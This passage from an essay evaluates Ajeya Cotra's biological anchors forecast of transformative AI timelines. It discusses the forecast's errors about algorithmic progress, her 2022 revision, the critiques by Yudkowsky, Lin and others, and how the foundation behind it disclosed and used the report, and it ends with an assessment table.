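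Cotra later found that she had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting that makes the forecast date about two and a half years earlier. Correcting her assumption about training data may make it later. She assumed that a model ten times as large needs about six times as much data, but researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that it needs ten times as much.

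### Errors that better inputs would not fix

The model's structure also had faults. Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the computation required, but fixed trends for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that fixing these trends made the forecast overconfident.

The simplified calculation treats each anchor as a single number. At the slow rate of algorithmic progress, only the lifetime anchor is affordable by the end of 2030, which gives a probability of 5%. At the fast rate of 200%, the short-horizon and genome anchors are also affordable, which raises the probability to 30%. Someone who gave the fast rate just a 20% chance would therefore get 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, twice the original figure. Cotra described her doubts about algorithmic progress in her text but did not include them in her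 probabilities.

The model also left out the help AI would give to AI research. Tom Davidson added this in a 2023 successor, and according to Alexander, it moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with newer data, and he counts this as a success for the general approach, but that gives the biological part too much credit. In *Takeoff speeds update*, new figures for computing power and algorithms moved the date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Getting to about 2030 also meant cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The lower figure came from a guess that AI in 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the author admits is hard to ground in data. So the method of multiplying spending, prices and algorithmic gains has held up well, but there is still little evidence that brains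 or evolution indicate how much computation is enough.

### The revision of 2022

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds.

The first reason she listed was that a less capable model could be transformative than she had assumed. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop AI that automates the rest. She had also come to doubt that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible and lowered the estimated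 training computation. Her other reasons included the cheaper computation, surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, and the prospect that useful AI would attract more research money and speed up research.

These are sensible reasons, but changing the target makes the forecast harder to score. Some of the ten-year shift came from forecasting an easier event, and the update doesn't separate that part from the rest.

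Cotra's update also left the largest error, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, in place. A commenter asked her whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested one year. A reader replying to Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. When a model has that many adjustable assumptions, its forecast date can become more accurate without anyone correcting the assumption that was wrong.

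Reasoning training doesn't fit easily into the model's structure. A user can count it as an unusually large algorithmic gain, but only after someone has measured the gain. *A*(*t*) also covers only training, while reasoning models use extra computation every time they answer. Alexander thinks the effect was too small to matter in a model that spans twelve factors of ten. He is probably right if the forecast date is in the 2050s, but at the growth rates since 2020 a factor of ten moves the date by about a year, which matters a good deal if the forecast is for 2030.

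The original equation for algorithms has no term for AI-assisted research. A user could raise the rate by hand each year, but the most important part of the forecast would then come from outside the model. METR now attributes most of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI, so a fixed rate is no longer a reasonable simplification.

### Critics and defenders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, attacked the report in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a set of imaginary dialogues. He argued that AI and brains use computation so differently that we can't infer what one needs from what the other uses. He thought we might as well predict that the first AGI will run on 20 watts because a brain does.

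Yudkowsky's better argument was that the median of an estimate built on today's methods will tend to be too late. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so the most efficient method they know today sets an upper limit on the computation that training will need later. He also proposed a back-test of the assumption that the computation needed halves every two to three years. At that rate, AI had become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. In 2006 researchers were just learning to train networks with many layers, and Yudkowsky found it absurd that a developer with 50 times the computing power could reproduce the AI of 2021 using only the methods known then.

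Both arguments were about the input that turned out to be least accurate. But Yudkowsky gave no date to compare with Cotra's, and he expected AGI to come by some route that nobody in 2021 could describe. Alexander sees no such route so far, only deep learning improving faster than Cotra assumed.

*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* summarises Lin's objections, most of which would make the date later. In 2022 she argued that the network designs of the time might never scale up to AGI, and she questioned using evolution as an upper bound. Trial-and-error search can find a general intelligence only if one is among the designs searched, and nobody knows how to specify such a set of designs. Progress since then is evidence against her first objection, but the second still stands and is a reason to keep some probability on very late dates.

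Of the critics, the blogger nostalgebraist came closest to identifying the fault. He mentioned, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her algorithm forecast on one paper about image classifiers. His main complaint, that the model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue, has mattered much less. This is a reason to check a forecast's least-researched input first, even when the debate is about a larger question.

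Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report doesn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits. The method can only limit how late transformative AI arrives. If scaling up 2020 methods is an expensive way to build it, the date when that becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, but a cheaper method could arrive much sooner. The model's 8% probability of arrival by 2030 therefore should not have reassured anyone, though Cotra thought that figure was probably too high because the model left out obstacles such as regulation.

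A stronger defence is that people can correct an explicit model when it is wrong. Because Cotra wrote down each input and its source, others could trace most of the error to one number and recalculate the date. Nobody can do that with an expert who only says "2050". But Alexander's diagnosis appeared more than five years after the report, too late to help people who had already acted on the original date.

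### Disclosure and the use of the report

Cotra's disclosure was unusually good. In her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were in flux and might contain errors. She said the conclusions did not yet represent the foundation's view, and she asked people not to share the main graphs on social media. Readers could download the model and change its inputs. In her 2022 update, she described pressures on her judgment in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and she spent little time imagining worlds where AI progressed slowly.

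The conflict of interest is less obvious than a company's. The foundation had reason to want a good estimate because it was deciding how to spend its money. But it was also the main funder of many of the people best able to criticise the report. Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the foundation had $20 billion and probably controlled most of the money in AI safety.

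People dispute how much the forecast influenced that money. Yudkowsky claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the foundation's long timelines had controlled its funding and crowded out better judgments. A researcher whose group had received grants from the foundation replied that a 30-year median was a fair summary of its view in 2020, but made little difference to technical grants. He argued that funders mostly want to act on the chance that AI comes early, because they can have more influence if it does. He also recalled a member of the foundation's staff refusing to tell him their view on a question, for fear that grantees would adapt to it.

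Cotra's account of the 2022 revision partly supports him. She wrote that shorter timelines should in theory have moved money from other causes to AI, but that the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI and could not find and evaluate enough good grants. That suggests the forecast date had little effect on total AI spending in 2022, though it may still have influenced which projects people proposed. All of this evidence comes from people's memories. A funder could settle such questions in future by recording which grants depended on which forecast dates.

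### From four findings to a verdict

Averaging scores across the criteria would be a mistake. Cotra's openness can't make up for a bad estimate of algorithmic progress, and even a perfect data set is no use if the forecaster never says what they are predicting.

Each kind of fault calls for a different response. If the target is unclear, someone must define it before the assessment can continue. Poor fit is a reason to be less confident in the conclusion and to widen its range of dates. A forecast that can't adapt may still be useful for a year or two, so the assessor should give it an expiry date. A fault in disclosure or use should affect who relies on the forecast, and for what, but it lowers the forecast's weight only where readers can't check the evidence.

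The criteria can also conflict, as they did in Cotra's 2022 revision. The lower bar made her forecast more useful, since automated AI research is an earlier and more urgent event than an industrial revolution, but it also meant that her new dates couldn't be compared directly with those from 2020. She could have avoided this problem by also giving updated dates for the old target.

Fit and adaptability conflict when a modeller adds feedback from AI to AI research, because the model can then follow a changing field but needs inputs that nobody had measured in 2020. An assessor should prefer a simple trend for short-range forecasts and the more flexible model, with a wider range of dates, for long-range ones.

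A commenter on the 2022 update called Cotra's slower algorithmic rate "conservative", but whether it was depends on which error matters more. Assuming slower progress reduces the risk of a false alarm and increases the risk of preparing too late. This is another reason to keep safety margins out of the estimate.

A good verdict also separates what readers could have known at publication from what emerged later. At publication, they could see that the target was hard to observe and that one influential input rested on six image classifiers, but they could not have known that the right figure was 200%. The first kind of finding counts against the forecast's validity, while the second affects only its accuracy. The sheet below lists the two separately and states what someone could still use the forecast for.

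| Item | Assessment of biological anchors, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | 50% chance that training a transformative model is affordable by about 2050 (8% by 2030, 78% by 2100) |
| Clarity | Partial. The affordability calculation is explicit, but observers might take years to agree that the target had been met. The 2022 revision lowered the bar. |
| Fit, as visible in 2020 | Weak on algorithms: one main source, slowed by judgment and entered as a fixed trend. The biological anchors were plausible but untested. |
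| Fit, in hindsight | Spending and prices were roughly right at first. Algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. |
| Adaptability | Poor without a new structure. Users can add reasoning training only after measuring it, and AI-assisted research has no place in the equations. Expired by about 2023. |
| Responsibility | Very good disclosure, but the stated doubts did not widen the probabilities. The effect on grants is disputed. |
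| Verdict for a reader in 2020 | Use it to take AI within a few decades seriously. Treat the low probabilities for early dates as unreliable. |
| Verdict now | Do not use its dates. Its breakdown into spending, prices and algorithms is still a good check on other forecasts. |
| What would change this | Evidence that brain-based estimates predict the computation AI needs for particular abilities, or a long slowdown in algorithmic progress |
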